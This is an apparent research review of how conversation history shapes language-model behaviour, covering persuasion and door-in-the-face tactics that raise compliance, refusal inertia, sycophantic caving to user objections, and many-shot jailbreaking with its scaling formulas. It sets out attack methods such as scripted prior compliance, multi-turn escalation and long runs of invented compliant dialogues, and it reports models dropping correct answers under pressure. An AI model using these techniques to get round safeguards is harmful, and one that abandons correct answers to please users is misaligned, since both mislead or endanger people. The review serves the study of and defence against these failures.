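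The change of models is a more likely cause. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models often become less compliant when they detect a tactic, so the researchers had to make some of their cues subtler. The 16 points therefore measure how models respond to persuasion that the researchers had adapted to them, and a clumsier attempt might achieve less or backfire. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, in *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, that it would be surprising if the problem ever disappeared completely.

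### A control with nothing before it

The wording of a request can matter as much as any principle of persuasion. In the preliminary study, the control for commitment was the request alone, and GPT-4o mini granted it 0.7% of the time when it concerned the drug. The control for liking put a few polite remarks before the same request, in a single message, and the model granted it 99.9% of the time. The polite remarks therefore raised compliance as much as an earlier yes did. In the 2026 study, compliance with the seven controls ranged from 19% to 57%, a difference of 38 points, while commitment raised compliance by 36 points.

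Matched controls are meant to deal with this by varying only the principle. But the control for commitment is again the bare request, with no earlier exchange. The persuasive version adds a question, a full answer about a related substance, and the appearance that the model has already granted a request of this kind. Any of these could explain the 36 points.

Jordan also reports that the researchers scripted the earlier compliance and inserted it, so the models in the commitment condition had not generated it themselves. An ordinary user of a chat website would first have to get the model to grant the smaller request, which is probably easy if the request is innocuous.

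### Asking for too much first

Jordan's own experiment has the kind of controls that the commitment test lacks, though it studies the opposite technique and uses milder requests. Each of its 60 small requests is for an opinion on which institution of a certain type, such as an airline, is the worst in some respect. The larger version is a request to rank every such institution, present the ranking as objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagrees.

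Nine models received each small request in four conditions:

- on its own;
- after a harmless factual question about the same type of institution;
- after the larger version of a different request, which the model was expected to refuse;
- after the larger version of the same request, which it was also expected to refuse.

Jordan repeated each case ten times. Each model wrote its own earlier replies, which stayed in the context. Two models from other companies judged the final reply, and it counted as compliance only if both agreed. The table shows the share of small requests that each model granted.

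| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
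| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The column for unrelated requests comes from a separate set of conversations. In that set, the rates for the direct request and the larger version were within about two points of those shown.

Door-in-the-face worked on four of Anthropic's five models. It backfired on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and on GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no clear effect on the other two models. General ability doesn't explain these differences. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted similar shares of the requests when asked directly, but on the same questions, door-in-the-face led Opus 5 to grant more and Gemini 3.1 Pro to grant fewer.

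The Opus 5 result is harder to interpret because the model's refusals were often incomplete. Both judges saw a clear refusal in only 57.5% of its replies to the larger version. It granted the small request 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal and at least 97% of the time in the other cases. In many of those other cases, it had already supplied part of the ranking. Much of the 65.8% therefore comes from conversations in which the model had begun to comply, which is closer to a foot in the door.

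Refusing still seems to have made Opus 5 more willing. The gap between 42.3% and 29.3% probably understates the effect, because clear refusals are likely to be most common on questions that the model also resists when asked directly. Comparing each question only with itself, Jordan estimates a rise of 27.0 or 33.7 points after clear refusals, depending on how the conversations are weighted. This estimate also has a weakness, because it selects conversations by what the model did during the experiment.

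The harmless question made all nine models less willing, by 17.8 points on average, even though answering it meant agreeing to a small request. Meincke and colleagues found that commitment made all three of the models they tested more compliant, and those three are among Jordan's nine. The studies ask for different things, but one possible reason for the contrast is that the earlier answer in the commitment test is a smaller instance of the act the user wants next. In Jordan's test, the earlier answer is to a factual question about airlines, which is a different act from judging an airline.

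### The scope of a refusal

Every model was more willing to comply after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated request. The difference ranged from 0.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.8 for Sonnet 5, and was statistically significant for seven models. In Jordan's terms, the concession made all nine models more willing, while the effect of having refused something varied by model family. Refusing made Haiku 4.5 much less willing, and the concession recovered only part of that loss. For Opus 5, both effects were positive.

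Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent with the scope of its refusal, which is whatever its stated reason rules out. Suppose a model declines to rank every airline because no such ranking could be objectively correct. It can then name one airline as a matter of opinion without contradicting itself, because the smaller request no longer asks for an objective ranking. But if a model declines to write instructions because they are harmful, the same reason rules out a shorter version.

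Jordan tested a wider range of requests using 399 cases from public collections, each of which a particular model sometimes refused and sometimes granted. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Door-in-the-face produced no significant gain in compliance on any of the six models. It appeared to lower Opus 5's compliance by 13.3 points, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 30 requests. Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on every attempt.

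The rewriting shows that changing the task in a request can change whether a model refuses, even when the topic stays the same. It doesn't directly test whether models track the scope of their earlier refusals. To test that, Jordan had predicted that Opus 5 would give way if it had first refused because it would be guessing, and hold firm if it had refused because the act was wrong. Two coding agents agreed that 53 of the 60 direct refusals were of the first kind, but they didn't agree on any of the second kind, so the two kinds couldn't be compared. Refusals in the public collections were of the second kind, and Opus 5 showed no gain there, but those requests differ in many other ways.

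Scope also can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly stopped answering the same 60 questions on which Opus 5 became more generous. The content of the refusals may explain part of the difference. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the larger version with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In the tests on public collections, requests already covered by such an offer succeeded much more often, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one. To test whether the offer itself matters, Jordan proposes inserting the same refusal with and without it.

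A simpler explanation may also account for some of the apparent effect of a concession: repetition. The larger request contains most of the small one, so the model has effectively received the same question twice by the time the small request arrives. Sending the small request twice, with a refusal in between, would show how much of the effect comes from repetition.

None of the 5,400 replies that followed the larger version mentioned a persuasion tactic. Jordan concludes that the backfires don't come from models recognizing the tactic, although a reply may not reveal everything that affected it.

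### Do earlier refusals protect a model?

If a model continues the policy in its previous turn, a refusal left in the context should make later attacks harder. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) ran automated five-turn attacks on six models in several languages. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations. In the 29% of conversations that began with a refusal, they succeeded only 6.64% of the time. These figures imply a success rate of about 74% when the first reply was not a refusal.

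Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference between 74% and 7% to the refusal that remains in the context. But they didn't randomly assign which conversations began with a refusal. Models are more likely to refuse blatant requests at the start, and those requests are probably harder to get through at any stage, so some of the difference must come from the requests themselves.

*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) uses the term "refusal inertia" for the same idea. Its attacker tried to talk DeepSeek-Chat into false facts, with up to eight attempts per fact, each in a fresh conversation so that the model never saw its earlier refusals. The basic attacker succeeded on 96% of 50 subjects. This is weak evidence for inertia, because an attacker with an independent one-in-three chance on each attempt would also succeed on about 96% of subjects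 within eight attempts. The useful comparison is with the same eight attempts inside one continuous conversation.

Experiments give firmer evidence when the researchers decide whether the conversation contains a refusal. Jordan reports that Wei and colleagues (2023) reduced attack success by inserting invented examples of refusals. In Jordan's own tests, an unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance with the 60 opinion requests on five of the nine models, but raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. The refusal may not have caused these drops, because a harmless question that the model had answered also lowered compliance. On GPT-5 mini, the harmless question lowered it considerably more than the refusal did.

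The difference between the two is clearer in the requests from public collections. A harmless first question had little effect on compliance or slightly raised it, while an unrelated refusal lowered it for every model with at least 20 requests, including Opus 5. So an earlier refusal seems to offer some protection when a user wants usable content, which is where most of the danger lies. The protection lasts only while the refusal stays in the context, so a user can remove it by starting a new conversation.

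### Act, topic or precedent?

At least three explanations could account for the commitment effect. The model may be staying consistent with its own earlier answer, as foot-in-the-door theory would suggest. The earlier exchange may have changed the topic, so that the next request looks like part of a chemistry lesson. Or the earlier answer may show that the assistant in this conversation answers such questions, in which case it wouldn't matter who wrote that answer. The argument over GPT-4o's essays about Putin depended on a similar distinction between the model's own behavior and the rest of the context.

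A change of topic probably isn't enough. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, uses a signal in a model's activations to detect requests that call for a refusal. Harmful requests triggered the signal 93.0% of the time on their own, and 89.5% of the time after a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. Jordan's harmless questions, also on topic, had little effect on requests for usable content. Neither result applies exactly to Meincke and colleagues' experiment, because they deliberately chose borderline requests, which a change of topic might affect more than it affects plainly harmful ones.

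There is good evidence that one answer in the model's turn can affect the next when everything else stays the same. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open models pairs of harmless yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and measured the change in the second:

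coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". If a model is equally likely to say "Yes" or "No" after a first "No", a coupling of 1 means it says "Yes" about 73% of the time after a first "Yes". The two conversations differ in only one token, so the topic and the length of the history can't explain a difference in the model's answers.

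Armstrong traced most of the coupling to one direction in each model's activations. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random one left most of it. The strength and sign of the coupling depended on how the two questions were related inside the model, so the models weren't simply repeating the word "Yes". In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed the way the same internal record pushed a later answer. Something similar might explain the opposite reactions to a refusal that Jordan found, though nobody has shown that the two share a mechanism.

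This design rules out a change of topic as the explanation. But because the first answer is always in the model's turn, it can't show whether the model is influenced by having given that answer or by having it in the context as a precedent. The design also measures opinions and factual judgments, which may work differently from willingness to help with something harmful. Attackers can exploit the effect whatever its cause. In multi-turn escalation, they start with a harmless request and move in small steps to one that the model would refuse if asked directly.

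An experiment could separate the three explanations by keeping the text of the smaller request and its answer fixed while changing where the answer seems to come from. The answer could appear in a textbook passage, which supplies the topic but shows no assistant granting a request; in a transcript of a different assistant, which adds a precedent; or in the model's own turn. If the model granted the larger request more often with the transcript than with the textbook passage, the difference would measure the effect of the precedent. Any further increase with the answer in the model's own turn would measure the effect of the model appearing to have given the answer itself.

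Moving the answer out of the model's turn also changes the answer's position in the conversation, which was a problem in Tsui's experiment too. Another version could leave the answer in place and add a note that another assistant wrote it. Wang and Koch found that such labels greatly affected GPT-4o's opinions but had very little effect on GPT-5.4's. If requests work the same way, most of the commitment effect in newer models would come from precedent, and telling a model that it had not written the earlier answer would do little to protect it.

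## Why does a model both cling to its answers and give way to objections?

A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones and make it stick to a position, yet chatbots often apologize and drop a correct answer when a user merely asks whether they are sure. GPT-4o showed both behaviors in a single experiment. It changed its answer 0.7% of the time when it could see that answer and received no advice, but 83.8% of the time when it was told that another model disagreed.

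Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They conclude that the model has two separate biases, one toward its own earlier answers when they are visible to it and one toward advice that contradicts them.

### With the answer shown or hidden

The researchers asked each model which of two latitudes belonged to a particular city. A second message then described advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The researchers made up this adviser and chose both its recommendation and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The adviser agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no recommendation. The researchers left the first answer visible in half of the cases and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

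Researchers can measure a model's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gives the two options, then ask again with that answer removed from the context. Psychologists can't hide an answer from people this way, because people remember what they said.

Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It changed 32.5% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1% when it could. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the adviser gave no recommendation, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Seeing its answer also raised its confidence in it by an average of 21 percentage points, although the answer contained only what Gemma could work out again from the question.

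People tend to think better of an option after choosing it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports signs of this bias in experiments on 19 models, using tasks adapted from research on people.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three possible explanations. One was that Gemma was simply copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and put the wrong number in its earlier turn. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so its answer still depended on the question. Gemma did much better than the models in Tsui's experiments usually did with planted errors, perhaps because here a user was asking for a final answer.

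Another possible explanation was that anything in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context too. Gemma still changed fewer answers when they were visible (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

In the last test, the researchers told Gemma that the earlier answer came from another language model of similar size, and Gemma no longer clung to it. Gemma changed 31.3% of the answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant.

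This is good evidence that apparent authorship matters, because the visible answer was the same kind of text as before. We would expect a careful reasoner to do the reverse, since a model's own earlier answer comes from the knowledge it is about to use again and adds nothing, while another model's answer might contain new information. The control isn't perfect, because the new label also included a note that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The effect may also be weaker in current models, as it was in Wang and Koch's experiment with authorship labels.

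### How far should an objection move a model?

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a calibrated agent should have after hearing from an adviser. If the agent's confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, then:

new confidence = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance that the model is wrong and the adviser right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Since they disagree, one of these must be true, so the model's new confidence should be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it.

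By this rule, an agent should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma kept its answer more than half of the time only if its confidence was at least 96%. The threshold was 92% for a 60% accurate adviser, and still 77% for a 50% accurate one, though advice no better than a coin toss should not change an answer.

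On average, opposing advice reduced Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule calls for. In the example, a drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice had nearly the right effect, at 1.095 times the correct amount. Three other models showed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of answers each model changed after opposing advice, and the ratio of its drop in confidence to the correct drop when its answer was hidden.

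| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Excess drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

A fifth model, from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, so the researchers did not analyze it further. None of the five is a current model.

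The two biases have opposite effects on a model's confidence, and in Gemma they partly cancel out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low when its answer was hidden but only 9 points too high when the answer was visible. Training that removed only the clinging might therefore make a model like Gemma worse at handling objections. In GPT-4o, making the answer visible did little to offset the effect of an objection, and confidence was still 25 points too low.

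Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, a common explanation for sycophancy. They add that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because the models didn't give too much weight to agreement and held on to their answers when those answers were visible. Conversational habits might also contribute. People seldom mention an adviser's opinion unless they think it matters, so a model trained on human writing could treat even a worthless objection as a hint that its answer is wrong.

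### Doubt, disagreement and a rival answer

When a question has only two options, rejecting one also recommends the other. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated rejection from recommendation by using questions with short free-form answers. After the model answered, the user asked again, agreed, said the answer was wrong, or supplied a specific answer, right or wrong. Models often changed their answers when the user supplied one, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. Asking again or agreeing almost never corrected an error. Saying an answer was wrong without supplying another unsettled correct answers but didn't correct wrong ones.

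Tran then took 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked a second time. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

An objection that gives no reason can help a model correct its mistakes if the model can reason at enough length before answering again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, without a reason, that their answer didn't seem right. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Guessing can't explain the higher correction rate, because with four options a model that always switched at random would correct only a third of its errors.

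Whether an objection helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B started at 66.0%, so the change is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 points. With the same two rates, objections would lower accuracy if the initial accuracy were above c ÷ (c + k), or about 76%, because the model would have more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct. Counting only abandoned answers therefore doesn't show whether the objections helped.

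Naming a rival answer puts much more pressure on a model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that models gave up only a few percent of the answers they were surest of when the user suggested a wrong answer in the original question. When the user suggested it after the model had answered, OLMo-2 gave up all of its surest answers, and Llama-3.1 and Mistral gave up nearly all of theirs, even though the models' own answers were visible to them.

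Having already answered did protect some other models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) made a similar comparison with models that read images as well as text. On most of the datasets, pressure affected the models' reasoning less after they had answered than when it was part of the question. For Grok 4.2 Reasoning, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were about 41 times as high when the pressure came with the question. On a set of questions about pathology images, pressure had more effect after the models had answered. A previous answer seems to give the model something to be consistent with, but also to make the user's suggestion look like a correction. Which effect is stronger depends on the model and the task.

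The strength of the objection should matter too. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) had four models rate 12 health claims and write a counterclaim to their own position on each. They then showed each model its counterclaim but attributed it to another source, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and cited evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. The models moved toward the counterclaim most readily when the original claim was sensible but stated in absolute terms. They rarely moved far on clearly false claims, and showed no consistent tendency to hold their original positions more firmly when challenged.

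Qi and Lerman scored each shift relative to the strength of the source and evidence. They describe the scores on clearly false claims as near zero, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.264 on those claims, compared with 0.323 on exaggerated ones. When the evidence was weak, a more prestigious source alone produced a larger shift.

### After the first concession

After a user talks a model out of a correct answer, the model may still be giving the wrong one several messages later, for at least three possible reasons. The user may still be pressing the point. Even if the user has stopped, their earlier claims are still in the context, where the model may treat them as evidence. The model's own concession is also in the context, and the model may be staying consistent with it.

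Most multi-turn tests of sycophancy combine three possible influences on a model's answer. SYCON Bench, as *FIGS* (2026) describes it, puts a model through five rounds of disagreement and records when it first changes sides and how often it switches. In its debate setting, the user repeats the same objection word for word in every round. A model that stays on the user's side in round four may be deferring to that round's objection, the earlier ones, or its own reply in round three.

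*SPINE* (2026) extends the conversation to as many as 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is more realistic, but it makes the causes harder to separate because a concession also changes what the user says next. Another benchmark, SycEval, is usually cited for the claim that concessions last. According to *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), SycEval found that models that had yielded to a user often kept seeking agreement in later turns. Any of the three causes could produce this persistence.

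Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, removed the first cause by having the user stop. The user argued for a fixed wrong answer with growing insistence, then asked the model to ignore all of that and answer from factual knowledge. The study measured how much of the effect remained:

gap = probability of the wrong answer after the request − its probability in a fresh conversation

On a set of hard questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.091 in a fresh conversation, 0.915 under pressure and 0.750 after the user asked it to ignore the pressure. That left a gap of 0.659 between the last probability and the first. Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost completely on a set of common misconceptions, with a gap of 0.011, but had a gap of 0.262 on the hard questions. Across seven open models and both sets, the average gap was 0.303.

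Long conversations on neutral subjects produced no such gap. Conversations that mentioned the wrong answer without a user arguing for it produced gaps of 0.046 to 0.165, so exposure to the answer accounts for at most about half of the average effect. The user's insistence, the model's replies or both must account for the rest. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two causes, since the history contained both the user's arguments and the model's replies.

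### Does the model's own concession hold it there?

No study described here isolates the effect of a concession the model itself made. Several come close, but each omits a different part of the problem.

Li and colleagues used a suitable method, replacing only the model's earlier replies, but nobody in their conversations had argued the model out of anything. Among tasks scored as pass or fail, the replacement turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. It raised the average score of four models but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.149.

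Armstrong's experiments with pairs of yes-or-no questions also isolate the model's own answer, and Armstrong points out that the model is never asked to agree with itself. But these conversations contain no user opinion, so the model's first answer isn't a concession to anyone.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a mistaken user. It compared conversations in which an assistant supported a user's wrong belief with ones in which it pushed back, then tested for sycophancy later. The systems used memory software, which stores notes from old conversations for use in new ones. With Zep, one such program, sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. With Mem0, another, the figures were 43.7% and 42.1%. The assistant's earlier replies clearly mattered with Zep. But the later model worked from notes instead of its own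 replies, and the supportive assistant hadn't started with the correct view and then abandoned it.

There is also evidence that the user's side of the conversation can be enough to make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of context from each of 38 users and found that it tended to have this effect. Memory profiles, which summarize the user, were associated with the largest increases. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Of the ten heads that contributed most when the model adopted a wrong answer the user had included in the original question, eight were also among the top ten when the user proposed the wrong answer after the model had answered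 correctly. This helps explain how the user's view comes to influence the model's answer, but it doesn't show why that influence lasts.

A model can say it agrees with an objection and still keep its answer, even within a single reply. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its full-length replies by conceding to the user, yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers on the same questions. When it had to answer immediately, with no room to concede or reason, it never changed an answer. Something it wrote before answering must have led to the changes, but a polite concession was usually not enough.

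The content of the reasoning may matter more. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) had a reasoning model continue from different points in its own chain of thought to find sentences that strongly affected whether it agreed with the user. The study found 1,462 such sentences in 101 replies where the model gave in, and only 360 with a comparable effect in 408 replies where it stayed correct. The most common type, at 41%, was a plausible but false argument for the user's answer. The model wrote these arguments in its reasoning, before replying to the user.

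Researchers could answer the question directly by taking Shnaidman's conversations, keeping the user's messages, and replacing the model's concessions with neutral acknowledgements of the kind Li and colleagues used. If the gap stayed the same, the user's words would explain all of it. If it shrank, the difference would measure the effect of the model's own concessions. That effect may be modest, since in Wang and Koch's tests the source of an adopted opinion made no detectable difference to how firmly models held it.

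Whether a concession can be undone depends less on what caused it than on whether the text is still in the context. Shnaidman tested ways to restore normal behavior in 14 combinations of model and question set. By a strict standard, two recovered when the user admitted having been wrong, three when the model had to verify its answer, 11 when a neutral summary replaced the history, and all 14 when the history was deleted. But deletion can't help with errors that didn't come from the conversation. Tran took the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B kept getting wrong and asked them in a new chat, and the model got all 81 wrong again.

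## Why do invented examples of past behaviour change the next answer?

Someone who can write the conversation history can invent earlier turns in which the assistant has already behaved as they want, rather than talking the model out of its answer over several turns. The model then tends to behave the same way in its next reply. This is few-shot self-imitation ("shot" is the field's word for an example in a prompt). Meincke and colleagues inserted a single earlier answer in their commitment test. Other researchers have inserted hundreds and measured how the effect grows with the number of examples.

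### Hundreds of invented dialogues

During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested how an attacker could use the extra room. They had a model without safety training write question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant complied with requests it should have refused. They then shuffled the pairs, formatted them as one long dialogue and put a new request at the end.

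The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. In another test, the invented examples showed an assistant answering ordinary questions with insults. Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time after about eight examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On yes-or-no questions about personality, about 128 examples made all five models tested, including GPT-4, give psychopathic answers almost every time.

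Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones seem to resist better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed templates, one of which supplies a few examples, on two recent Anthropic models. Across all six templates, 0.17% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Even if every success on Opus 4.8 came from the template with examples, that template's success rate would be about 1%. Franco did not test prompts with hundreds of examples, so these results are weak evidence about the long version of the attack.

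### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

−E[log P] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, and E means the average over many requests. The left side measures how improbable the reply is, with zero meaning certain. C sets this improbability after one example, α sets how quickly it falls with more examples, and K is its floor.

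Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The left side then halves each time the number of examples quadruples. After one example it is 8, so the probability of the harmful reply is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. After 16 examples it is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and the probability is 13.5%. After 64 it is 1, and the probability is 36.8%.

If K is zero and both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the formula gives a straight line. C determines the intercept, which is the line's height at one example, and α determines the slope. A defense could raise the intercept or flatten the slope, and the table uses illustrative numbers to show how different the results would be.

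| Examples | No defense (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 8, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 1.8% |

Doubling C makes the harmful reply about 3,000 times less likely after one example, which would look like a great success in a test with short prompts. But the attacker can cancel this by using four times as many examples. The flatter slope makes no difference after one example, but with it the attacker would need about a billion examples to make the harmful reply 36.8% likely.

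Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the slope roughly unchanged. This held for both supervised training on sample replies and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well. They then added attack prompts to the training data, each containing up to ten examples and paired with a harmless reply, and again only the intercept changed.

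A higher intercept may be enough to stop the attack if the extra examples it requires don't fit in the context window. But Anil and colleagues showed that combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak could lower the intercept again. Larger models tended to have steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples.

The same kind of formula also described harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. The attack therefore probably relies on the same in-context learning that lets a model learn a translation task from three examples. If so, it may be hard to flatten the slope for harmful behavior without making the model worse at learning from examples in general.

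### Which character is speaking?

One explanation is that the examples act as precedents, as a single earlier answer may in the commitment effect. Safety training makes the model likely to respond as an assistant that refuses harmful requests, but each invented reply is evidence that a different character is speaking.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula based on Bayes' rule. In slightly simplified notation:

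log-odds of the new character = b + γ · N^β

N is the number of examples. b is the starting log-odds, which are strongly negative for a character that training has suppressed. γ is the weight of the evidence, and β is less than 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones.

If b is −6, γ is 1 and β is 0.5, the new character starts with a probability of about 0.2%. This rises to 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly around a tipping point, then slowly again.

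Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, using personas such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They also pushed the model's activations toward or away from each persona, which corresponds to changing b in the formula. The predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. They had fitted the formula to the same model's behavior at other strengths of push, so its predictions for new strengths depend on those measurements.

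This account could explain why safety training changes the intercept but not the slope. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behavior, which changes b in the formula, but the model still used the examples as evidence, and enough of them brought the behavior back. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that models use Bayes' rule, since formulas with no such basis fit the data about equally well.

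The account also fits what Anil and colleagues found when they tried to get Claude 2.0 to help with deception using examples from other categories of harm. Examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A natural reading is that the mixture suggests an assistant that will answer anything, whereas the narrow set suggests one that is careless about only one subject.

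### A small amount of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the attack by a change in the model's activations. They put between 1 and 16 invented examples before the same harmful request, recorded the activations at the request's last token, and compared them with those for harmful and harmless requests without examples. With one example, the activations lay among those for the harmful requests. They moved steadily as the number of examples grew, and with 16 they lay among those for the harmless requests, which the model normally answers.

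Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as implicit optimization, meaning that the context acts like a small amount of fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning nudges the weights so that each training example's reply becomes more likely. In their account, examples in the context shift the activations in the same direction, although the stored weights stay the same and the effect disappears with the conversation. They write the shift approximately as:

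shift ≈ −η · average of (J · gᵢ)

gᵢ is the change in weights that would make the reply in example i less likely, so subtracting it makes that reply more likely. J describes how the activations respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the step size.

Chen and colleagues call this a proof, but the derivation begins by defining the new activations as those of a model that has taken a fine-tuning step. It shows where fine-tuning would move the activations, not that examples in the context move them there. The formula also averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so a hundred similar examples would produce no more drift than ten unless η also grew. Yet the account is supposed to explain why drift grows with more examples. The drift is a useful finding, but its equivalence to fine-tuning remains an analogy.

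The two explanations are compatible, because the first describes what the model infers from the examples and the second describes one way a transformer might carry out that inference.

### Do the examples have to look like the model's own?

Anil and colleagues changed the labels on the invented dialogue by swapping the user and assistant tags, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". None of these changes had much effect on the slope, and the attack seemed to become somewhat more effective. The examples therefore don't need the assistant's usual tag to work.

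Anil and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the substitute tags grew more like those of the real tags as the dialogue went on. The model can apparently learn from a consistent pattern which label plays which role, so it may still come to treat the replies as an assistant's even when the tags are changed.

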